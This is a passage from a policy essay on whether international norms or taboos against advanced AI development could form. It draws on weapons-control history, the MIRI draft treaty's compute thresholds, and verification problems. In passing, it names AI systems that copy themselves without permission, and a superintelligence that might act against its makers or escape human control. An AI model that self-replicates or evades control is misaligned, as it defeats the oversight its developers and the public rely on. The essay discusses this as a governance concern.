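Schelling held, as Tannenwald did later, that nuclear weapons stand apart mainly because people have traditionally treated them differently. A limit on AI could presumably come to stand out in the same way, through repetition, as long as people can tell when someone has violated it.

### Use, possession and development

A ban can forbid using a weapon, having it, or doing the work that leads to it. Governments have usually found it easiest to ban use first, as they did with gas.

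The use of a weapon is an event with a date, a place and often victims. Possession is easier to conceal. Developing a weapon involves many activities, such as hiring people, buying equipment and running experiments, and most of them look innocent on their own. States have banned development before, most sweepingly in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union helped write that treaty and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for about twenty years.

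The restraints on nuclear launch and autonomous weapons mainly concern use, while the two broadest AI restraints concern development. A bomb stays in its bunker until somebody decides to use it, so a norm against using it can prevent the harm. Supporters of the broadest restraints target development because many people who fear superintelligence think it might act against its makers' wishes, and a norm on use could not prevent that harm if no person were deciding what the system did.

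The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, has drafted a treaty for that purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the draft and adds a practical reason for acting early. Once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. A ban on possession would do little to help, because a trained model is a file that anyone with a copy and enough computers can duplicate and run.

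If these fears are justified, a norm against using superintelligence would come too late. The norm would have to apply to the work of building it, which looks like ordinary software engineering to outsiders and often to the people doing it.

### Weapons law is vague too

A norm does not need to define exactly what it forbids, since the law on chemical and nuclear weapons is vague in important places. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and factories make plastics with phosgene, which killed more soldiers than any other gas in the First World War. A treaty that banned a list of substances would either cripple the chemical industry or miss newly invented poisons.

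The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by counting every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medical research, police work and protection against gas. A drum of chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but may be a chemical weapon in an army depot. The convention's lists of chemicals mainly govern what states must declare and what inspectors visit. For example, a state must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year. The convention already forbade Novichok nerve agents as weapons when one poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, although they were on no list at the time.

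The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves even more undefined. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture" them, but the treaty does not define the word. In 1968 William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, told senators that his government would consider it a breach to build a prototype, or parts of no use except in a bomb, but not to enrich uranium under inspection for a peaceful programme. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for thousands of bombs, and remains a member in good standing, while diplomats have argued over Iran's enrichment plants for more than two decades.

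These vague norms on possession survived partly because they took much of their force from older, clearer norms against use. Governments may dispute whether a factory needs so much chlorine, but none defends dropping chlorine on a town. Inspectors also applied the vague rules to particular cases, so governments did not have to settle each one among themselves. And most states did not want the weapons, so few tested how much the rules allowed.

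The two broad AI restraints have little of this support. A ban on developing superintelligence can't draw on a clear norm about using it, because nobody has had one to use. The general purpose criterion would not help much either. It works for poisons because a toxic chemical becomes a weapon through its owner's intentions, and a waterworks that intends only to treat water with it threatens nobody. Companies that aim at superintelligence say that they mean to benefit humanity, and many of their staff probably do. Supporters of a ban think the system would be dangerous anyway, so a test of purpose would allow the developers they want to stop. The test suits narrower rules better, such as one against building an AI system to design nerve agents, which the chemical convention arguably forbids already.

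### Four proposed lines

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the simplest limit on AI so far when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government would breach this limit by letting a machine make that decision. The rule has no exceptions or numerical thresholds and is easy to understand. But it appears in a joint statement, not a treaty, and a breach would consist of software inside one of a state's most secret systems. Foreign governments would probably learn of it from a spy or a defector, or after a launch.

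Some cases near the line are also unclear. A president who has six minutes to decide and approves whatever the computer recommends is in control only formally. The Soviet Perimeter system, another borderline case, was designed during the Cold War to allow a launch after an attack had killed the leadership, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to give the final order. The forbidden act is clear despite these doubtful cases, much as nerve gas is clearly a chemical weapon even though tear gas is a doubtful case.

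The Global Call for AI Red Lines is much broader. More than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched it at the United Nations in September 2025 and asked governments to agree on lines by the end of 2026. They left the choice of lines open but offered examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, AI systems that pass themselves off as human, and systems that copy themselves without permission. Some of these would be easier to make taboo than others. A company that lets a chatbot pose as a human deceives a particular person, who may find out and complain. With self-copying, the system itself breaks the ban, perhaps without its developer knowing, and when someone finds the copy, the developer can call it an accident. A taboo is hard to build on an act that nobody decided to commit. A rule against releasing any system that has shown it can copy itself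 would at least apply to a human decision, but it would depend on tests, and experts would disagree about how to run them.

A third line comes from the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Tens of thousands of people signed it, Scher and colleagues report, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. What counts as a breach depends on what "development" means. If it means finishing a superintelligence, nobody has breached the ban yet. Others would learn of the first breach once the system had outdone people at nearly everything, and by then, if the signatories' fears are right, it might be too late to respond. If it means trying to build one, the breach is already public, since Scher and colleagues note that many AI laboratories openly aim to surpass humans at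 all cognitive tasks. A company could end that kind of breach by describing its goals differently while its engineers continued the same work.

The MIRI draft tries to avoid this problem by setting two compute thresholds, which are limits on the total number of arithmetical operations (FLOP) that computers perform in a training run. The thresholds stand in for how capable a model is.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
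|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

The draft also forbids anyone to gather more computing power outside monitored sites than sixteen H100s provide. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost about half a million dollars in 2025. At half their rated speed, they would take about two years to reach the upper threshold but only about a week to reach the lower one. The owner of a small private cluster could therefore break the approval rule without anyone noticing, though the cluster could do little harm by the upper standard.

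Crossing the upper threshold is the most precisely defined act considered here. Inspectors at a monitored site could see it coming or detect it as it happened, and elsewhere people would learn of it when somebody found the chips. But a precise limit doesn't necessarily stand out to the public. Scher and colleagues give training estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both are well above the proposed limit, yet people use these models without feeling that it was monstrous to make them. The draft's supporters admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they expect governments to adjust the thresholds, which also become less effective as training methods improve.

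An arbitrary number can carry moral weight if it stands in for something people already condemn. The age of consent varies from country to country, but people regard an adult who ignores it with horror because they condemn the sexual abuse of children. Few people feel strongly about a speed limit. The compute threshold cannot produce such horror by itself, but if the public came to regard building superintelligence as monstrous, it might also come to see crossing the threshold as more than a technical offence.

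The MIRI draft would also restrict research, because better algorithms would let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Its supporters want the restriction to be as narrow as possible and would leave projects such as self-driving cars alone. A researcher might breach it by working out a more efficient way to train a network. The method could work equally well for a car and a general-purpose model, and the researcher may not know beforehand which it will be used for. Scher and colleagues suggest that authorities could detect breaches through interviews and whistleblowers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That seems feasible as a police measure, but it is hard to imagine other researchers being repelled by a more efficient training method.

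### "Never" and "not until it is safe"

The Statement on Superintelligence and the MIRI draft both forbid superintelligence only until conditions they specify are met. This makes them more reasonable but also harder to turn into taboos.

A taboo keeps people from considering an option at all, but a ban that lasts only until something is safe keeps the option under consideration, because someone has to check whether the condition has been met. People who would gain from ending the ban can also make a respectable case that the latest evidence meets the condition, without having to defend breaking the rule. This problem arose with changes to human embryos that later generations would inherit. The organizers of a 2015 summit called such work irresponsible until researchers had resolved questions of safety and society broadly agreed. Three years later, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced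 the birth of edited twins. The norm did not collapse, since other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison, but he had been able to cite a later American report on the acceptable conditions as support.

The MIRI draft's conditions for ending the halt would leave even more room for argument. Scher and colleagues mention a research field with years of success in making AI systems do what people intend, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single project under global monitoring. They think the halt might have to last decades. They also foresee that leaders may weigh the danger of somebody else's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. It is sensible to plan for this, but a leader who weighs these dangers is no longer observing a taboo.

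Some conditional norms are very strong. Surgeons may not operate on a competent adult without consent, and most would find doing so abhorrent. Many states joined the Geneva Protocol on the condition that they could use gas against an enemy who used it first. In both cases, somebody can check fairly quickly whether the patient consented or the enemy used gas. A condition that an AI be safe is harder to check because it requires a forecast about a machine that nobody has built, and the people best qualified to make the forecast may work for the companies that want to build it. A trusted body that issued or refused permission would help, because the taboo might then attach to going ahead without permission, as it does to operating without consent.

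If campaigners called for a permanent ban, many signatories of a conditional ban would not follow them. People who hope that superintelligence will one day cure diseases can accept a delay but would reject a permanent ban. Scher and colleagues also look forward to a superintelligence that benefits humanity once the danger has passed, and they want a restraint that ends when the evidence changes. Taboos are hard to change with evidence, so a long halt that became a taboo might outlast the original reasons for it.

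The restraint on frontier development has the same difficulty in a milder form. Developers are expected to keep meeting its condition, so it resembles the licensing of medicines. Drug companies and regulators take licensing seriously, and selling an untested drug is a scandal, but nobody regards making new drugs as unthinkable.

### Why autonomous weapons lack a clear line

No clearer line has emerged for autonomous weapons, even though the restraint on them concerns use and has had more than a decade of diplomacy behind it. To explain why, Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compare the campaign against these weapons with two successful campaigns, against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines.

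Lasers seemed hard to ban because armies used them to measure distances, guide bombs and train soldiers, and a laser aimed at a tank's sensors might also blind the crew. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare. The United States and Britain preferred to prohibit only weapons designed to blind people permanently, and the American view prevailed in 1995. Diplomats drew the line by purpose, as the chemical convention does, so armies could keep their other lasers. The ban succeeded because people could easily imagine the effect it forbade.

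Generals, by contrast, had long treated landmines as a legitimate and useful weapon, so campaigners had to change how people saw them. They published pictures of injuries and figures from field hospitals, and compared mines to weapons of mass destruction because both kill indiscriminately. According to Rosert and Sauer, the 1997 treaty almost ended the use, production and trade of anti-personnel mines. But Al-Monitor (2026) reports that European countries have recently withdrawn from the treaty over the threat from Russia, so a recognizable weapon and a vivid injury were not enough to keep governments in the treaty once they felt endangered.

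An autonomous weapon has no characteristic shape and causes no characteristic injury. Rosert and Sauer point out that autonomy is a function engineers can add to almost any weapon. The same drone may run under remote control in the morning and by itself in the afternoon, and an observer on the ground could not tell the difference. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that some autonomous weapons do not rely on AI. Campaigners have also argued that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. That argument was powerful against mines, but better software may weaken it for autonomous weapons.

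Rosert and Sauer therefore advise campaigners to seek a legal requirement for human control over the use of force instead of a ban on a type of weapon. They would base the case on human dignity, arguing that leaving a life-and-death decision to a machine offends dignity, however accurate the machine is. That is good advice, because better engineering cannot make the argument obsolete. A requirement for human control describes the problem more accurately than a weapons ban, but it gives up much of what makes a line focal, because control comes in degrees and a breach is hard to see. An army breaches the requirement by failing to do something, and the victim of a strike sees the same explosion whether or not a human was in control.

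A narrower ban, on autonomous weapons that target people, may come closer to a line that everyone can recognize. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants this ban along with one on autonomous weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. The rule "no machine may hunt people" is easy to remember and makes clear who the victims would be. But tanks have crews, so lawyers would still have to define when a weapon targets the vehicle and when it targets the people inside.

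### Where the talks stand

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A Group of Governmental Experts began work on autonomous weapons in 2017, and in September 2026 it agreed on elements of a possible set of rules.

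The group's definition supports Rosert and Sauer's doubts. It covers any combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The group's draft from the previous December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the components to be "functionally integrated". The lawyer Aurel Sari discusses the change in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A missile battery can fire without data from a military weather station, so the older wording would exclude the station. The chair of the talks said that the new wording means the same as the old. Sari doubts this, because the components that work together in a network of sensors and weapons may change from one attack to the next. On his reading, one cannot always say in advance which components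 make up the autonomous weapon.

The experts also shifted the rules further towards governing how weapons are used. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, the final version dropped references to design and development, as well as to ethics and to whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable. Governments that would not let a treaty on autonomous weapons mention development are unlikely to welcome one that forbids the development of more general AI.

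Support for a treaty has nevertheless grown. Thirty members of the convention backed a ban in 2020. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 70 members, a majority, in favour of negotiating binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in October a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument.

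The members met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the convention. Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries favoured binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but the members did not promise that it will be. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Campaigners called the mandate watered down. Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes the physicist and campaigner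 Max Tegmark complaining that states had agreed merely to talk for a fourteenth year.

A norm may still be forming despite the deadlock. The landmine treaty came out of a similar failure, when frustrated governments left this convention and negotiated among themselves. But the countries that now resist are leading makers of the weapons, so a norm would achieve little without them.

### Can one ban what does not exist?

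The objection that a technology does not exist yet, so any rule would be guesswork, is weak against a ban on autonomous weapons but much stronger against a ban on superintelligence. Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons have often raised it, and films have helped them, since the phrase "killer robots" makes people think of the Terminator. But Rosert and Sauer mention the Harpy, a munition already in service that finds and attacks targets by itself. By contrast, nobody has built a superintelligence, and nobody knows what one would look like.

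The Hague declaration banned gas shells before they existed, and the ban on blinding lasers came before armies had introduced them on the battlefield. But the history of the laser ban also shows that an early ban needs a harm people can already picture. When diplomats first discussed such lasers in the 1970s, they listed them under "future weapons", and the subject seemed less urgent than napalm, which was already burning people. The campaign advanced later, when the technology was closer and the Red Cross could describe the injury in detail. Although the weapon was new, people already knew what blindness was. They also know what a nuclear war would do, so a ban on machines that could start one would meet this requirement. The harm from superintelligence is harder to picture, and those who fear it disagree about how it would come about.

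Supporters of a ban can also reply that if the first superintelligence might escape human control, a rule that begins only once it exists would come too late. This is a good reason to want an early rule, but it does not settle what the rule should forbid. The Hague delegates had to guess how gas would be used, and they forbade projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas. In 1914 Germany fired shells that held both an irritant and shrapnel, so spreading gas was not their sole object. When its troops released gas from cylinders the following spring, German officials could point out that the declaration mentioned only projectiles. The Geneva Protocol closed both gaps, but the diplomats who wrote it already knew from the war how gas was used.

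## Can anyone see whether AI development is being held back?

Even a clear rule on AI would need people who can tell whether others are following it. Enforced restraint depends on this, but internalized restraint seems not to. For example, a surgeon who thinks it wrong to operate without consent doesn't need to be monitored.

But few people start out convinced. While a norm is forming, most of those who follow it do so under pressure or for advantage. They learn the rule partly by watching others condemn violators, which can't happen if nobody sees the violation. They also want to know that their rivals are holding back. If a government stops its programme while it suspects an enemy of continuing, some officials will soon call its restraint naive.

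But secrecy does not always harm a norm. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) mentions research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on a dilemma for governments that catch another state cheating. Publishing the evidence may set an example that gives other states less reason to comply.

AMC Insights (2026), an Uppsala University publication, reports that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and calls this a fragile political choice.

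### Telling one use from another

Almost every weapon has a related civilian technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why this has caused some arms control talks to fail and not others, and scores technologies on two dimensions.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the forbidden use of a technology from the permitted one, which here means telling military use from civilian use. It is high when the military version looks different, comes from different factories, is kept in different places and takes a long time to produce from the civilian one. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that cargo ships lack, whereas many military drones look just like civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It is high for cheap technologies with many uses and low for costly ones with a few special tasks.

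Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, and if the technology is everywhere, a close look reveals much besides what they came to check. States can usually cope with one of these difficulties. They let inspectors into nuclear plants because a visit reveals little about the rest of a country's military. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors because spies could recognize a battleship in a shipyard. Where both difficulties occur, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone", in which any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would reveal too much.

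Spacecraft entered the dead zone around 1970. In the 1960s American intelligence agencies were confident that they could recognize a bomb in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could ban such weapons without inspections. By the early 1980s satellites guided both armies and merchant ships, and a craft that could dock with a satellite for repairs could also wreck it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures required for inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

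Vaynman and Volpe study 24 weapon technologies, which they divide into 29 episodes because several changed character over time. By their own scoring, 23 episodes strongly support the theory and none contradicts it. That is impressive, but it is somewhat weaker evidence than these counts suggest, because only five episodes fall in the dead zone, and one of those concerns motor vehicles, which few governments probably ever wanted to limit.

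The scores also don't explain why states agreed to intrusive inspections for chemicals but to none for biology. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology get the same scores, since both are hard to tell from their civilian versions, rare in the armed forces and common in the economy. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put the two in different zones, so something besides the two dimensions must have made the difference.

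| | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Use in the armed forces | Use in the economy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Hardly, until the last steps towards a bomb | Narrow | Narrow | Treaty with inspections |
| Chemical | Hardly | Narrow | Wide | Treaty with inspections |
| Biological, since 1953 | Hardly | Narrow | Wide | Treaty without inspections |
| Frontier AI | Hardly | Spreading | Wide | No treaty |

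Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because any sign of what a system is for would lie deep in its code, and states would refuse to show the code for fear of exposing other weapons and commercial products. NIPP, an American think tank sceptical of arms control for AI, holds that AI is a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapons, and that arms control's methods of counting and capping do not suit it.

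This forecast is less certain than the historical findings behind it. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that only improve other weapons. Much of military AI fits that description, so their 29 episodes don't cover the technologies most like it. A ban on superintelligence would also apply to both armies and companies, so inspectors enforcing a compute threshold would only have to find out whether a training run was too big, not whether it was military or civilian. Large runs leave physical traces, which makes violations easier to recognize than Vaynman and Volpe assume. Integration would remain a problem, because inspectors would still have to enter buildings that hold other people's secrets.

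Vaynman and Volpe suggest that, for technologies in the dead zone, governments regulate behaviour instead of capabilities and watch for the effects of actions. The nuclear taboo already works this way. They admit that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for many harmful uses of AI, but not for a superintelligence that escaped control.

### What inspectors give away

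Fear of cheating cannot fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state that was complying could let inspectors in to prove it. Coe and Vaynman argue that openness can also make a state less secure. An agreement must reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it helps an enemy plan an attack.

They set this out in a model in which one state may arm in secret while another watches. Let λ be the chance that a round of secret work succeeds, and τ the chance that the watcher detects work that has not yet succeeded. The model assumes that everyone notices a finished weapon, so the cheating comes to light with probability

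λ + τ(1 − λ).

If λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.2, a state that relies on spies and satellites detects cheating 28 per cent of the time. Inspections that raise τ to 0.8 increase the detection rate to 82 per cent. The agreement holds if the risk of losing its benefits outweighs what the cheating state hopes to gain. But inspections also weaken the inspected state in any later war, and if they weaken it enough, no degree of openness will satisfy both sides. Cheating may be harder to detect with AI than this example assumes, because other governments might not notice that a finished system existed.

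Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes after the Gulf War but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed its own people on inspection teams. The inspectors wanted to see his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed the old programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office guarded his life. American officials took his refusals as proof that Iraq had not complied, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war.

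A state may also refuse inspection because it is weak. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections that would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down. A frontier developer that has fallen behind its rivals would have much the same reason to keep inspectors out as one that is cheating, so outsiders would learn very little from a refusal.

Narrower inspections can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, when the superpowers first discussed banning intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later realized that it could not accept them itself. Negotiators then worked out narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type but not how it was made. The treaty followed in 1987. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI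 Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, only one of which the treaty banned. Fujimoto and Benz say that no comparable measurement can yet show whether an AI system will be harmful.

Vaynman's two studies give different reasons why talks produced limits on long-range missiles in the 1970s, after a proposed freeze had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because armies moved the missiles into underground silos while the rockets stayed on open launch pads. Both probably mattered. If the second explanation matters more, better instruments will not be enough for AI, and developers may have to keep their largest training runs physically apart from other work so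 that outsiders can recognize them.

### What outsiders can see of AI

Clusters that train frontier models hold thousands of advanced chips, draw a great deal of electricity and need cooling, and satellites can find the largest sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey ways countries could check one another's claims about such work. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a global registry through which authorities would track chips from factory to user, and limits built into the hardware, though they concede that many of these tools are not ready. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, thinks enough preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before.

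Other parts of AI development leave little to see. A better training method may exist only in a few people's notes, and a copy of a trained model looks like any other data. A satellite cannot show what a training run is for. The same cluster may serve customers, scientists, an intelligence agency and an army. It would also keep running during a halt on new models, because people would still be using the old ones.

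Restraint is also harder to prove than activity. A developer can prove that it has trained a model by showing the model, but nothing it shows can prove that it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, calls this an asymmetric burden of proof, though it argues that verification may be workable.

AI companies could remove some doubt by publishing more. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges employees at these companies to press for a return to the older norm of sharing information about how models are trained. It argues that the leading American and Chinese companies already understand most of the general technical measures, so publishing them would hardly change the balance between the two countries. Outsiders would still have to rely on the companies to report honestly.

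Governments have barely begun to build monitoring systems of their own. Washington and Beijing discussed a way of notifying each other of serious AI incidents in September 2026, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that it was not yet operational. Later in November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has said publicly how anyone would monitor this. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and says that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

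In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These auditors may see far more than a satellite can, but a rival government has little reason to believe their reports.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

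In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

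The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which spread fallout that other countries could detect. France and China refused to sign it, but France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974 and China in 1980, and no state has held an atmospheric test since. Visibility was one reason they stopped, but people also feared the fallout.

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies the lesson to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. The agreement would give both sides warning but set no limits. He thinks it could appeal to both if neither expected a short lead in AI to become permanent. A country that did expect this would have good reason to refuse.

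Even then, he argues, improving one part of verification can worsen another. Better software for detecting undeclared runs can also reveal other details from harmless records, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. The monitored country worries about what a rival might learn from stored records years later, so it provides less information, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite this doubt to demand closer inspections, which increase the fear of spying. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) had already argued that technology that improves monitoring does not always make arms control easier, because the same information can bring a military advantage.

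Daley uses the test-ban debate to show how people exploit doubt. A large enough underground cavity can muffle a nuclear explosion, but nobody was sure how well this would work in practice. Opponents of a ban assumed it would work very well, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and how likely a cheat was to be caught. Both sides made technical claims, but science alone could not settle what counted as adequate verification.

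Daley identifies the pressures convincingly but does not show that they always prevail. The missile negotiators of the 1980s faced the same fears and addressed them by designing inspections that revealed less. Daley recommends something similar for AI, with the monitored side able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, though he calls it conjecture whether this could work against a determined state. He also recommends that both countries test the methods together before their positions harden, as a group of scientists did for the later test ban treaty. That group took two decades, which he thinks is too long for AI negotiators.

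Long arguments about inspections also work against a taboo, because they keep officials thinking about how a rival might cheat and what their own country would lose by complying.

### How a fixed threshold wears away

A compute threshold can stand in for capability only while the relation between the two stays roughly constant. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that better training methods would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. If efficiency improves by a factor *r* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*r*^*t* after *t* years.

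| | Efficiency improves 3 times a year | Efficiency improves 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

The slower rate is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, examined models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from five to fourteen months, or from a factor of about 5.3 a year down to 1.8. Six times a year is slightly above that range. It is still a reasonable figure for a fast case, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and a different team, produced somewhat higher estimates than the earlier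 paper.

Other researchers doubt that one rate fits every developer. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), attribute much of the measured gain to methods that help mainly in very large training runs, and conclude that small models have improved far more slowly. If they are right, the table overstates how quickly a small developer could match the capabilities that now take 10^25 operations to train.

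Even so, the effect on the MIRI draft is large. If efficiency improved a hundredfold, a capability that had required 10^24 operations, the draft's upper limit, would require only 10^22, its lower limit. This would take about four years if efficiency tripled each year, two and a half if it grew sixfold each year, and nearly eight at the slow end of Ho's range. Scher and colleagues hope to slow these gains by restricting research.

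Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the limit whenever a new model reaches a known level of performance with less computing. That is sensible regulation, and European law already allows officials to update a similar figure without new legislation. But a number that experts revise every year or two is unlikely to gain the authority of a long-standing prohibition. Revising it also would not solve the whole problem, because, as Daley notes, some newer systems gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, without a new training run.

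Some developers shorten the time available by releasing their models' trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run the models. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best of these open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A year earlier it had found lags of five to 22 months, depending on the test. The gap has probably changed since October 2025.

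Training an open-weight model also usually takes a large cluster, so the lag alone does not defeat a limit on training. The lag matters more for restraints on possession and use. Once an open-weight model has a dangerous ability, restraint depends on everyone who has downloaded the file, too many people for any inspector to check, rather than on a few companies that outsiders can watch.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

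Biological weapons are a test case for whether hidden breaches destroy a norm. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and a later attempt to add them failed, partly because of concerns about commercial secrets. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme, largely through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme.

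In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American government publicly suspected a weapons accident, but some respected American scientists found the meat story plausible. Foreign governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in its Biopreparat agency, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

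The restraint had failed in the Soviet Union, where it mattered most, and the lack of inspections seems to have made the failure worse. Nixon's restraint was real, but the people it might have influenced did not believe in it. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only when he visited the old American sites in 1991.

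The norm against biological weapons survived the Soviet Union's secret breach of the convention. The Soviet government never argued that such weapons were legitimate, and other members did not leave the convention when they learned of the breach. More than 180 states now belong to it. No government today admits to having biological weapons or claims a right to them, and open advocacy of them is rare even among soldiers. A norm can therefore survive hidden violations, although they leave states unable to be sure that others are complying.

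The norm against biological weapons is weaker support for an AI norm than it looks. Public silence about the weapons shows what people think is acceptable to say, but the Soviet Union kept silent while it stockpiled them. Many armies also considered them too slow and unpredictable to be very useful, so self-interest explains some of their restraint. The biological norm could draw on a very old horror of poison and disease, whereas companies pursue superintelligence openly and with investors' money.

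The Soviet programme also ended before anyone used its weapons in a war, so other countries had time to discover the breach and go on condemning it. They might not have that time if a secret programme built a superintelligence.

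## Can people reject a technology that benefits them?

When states renounced germ weapons and poison gas, civilians lost nothing they used. AI is different because so many people already benefit from it. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that more than 800 million people used its chatbot, ChatGPT, every week, and with rival products the total has very probably passed a billion since. People use these products to draft letters, fix code and ask about a rash. In science, two of the makers of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

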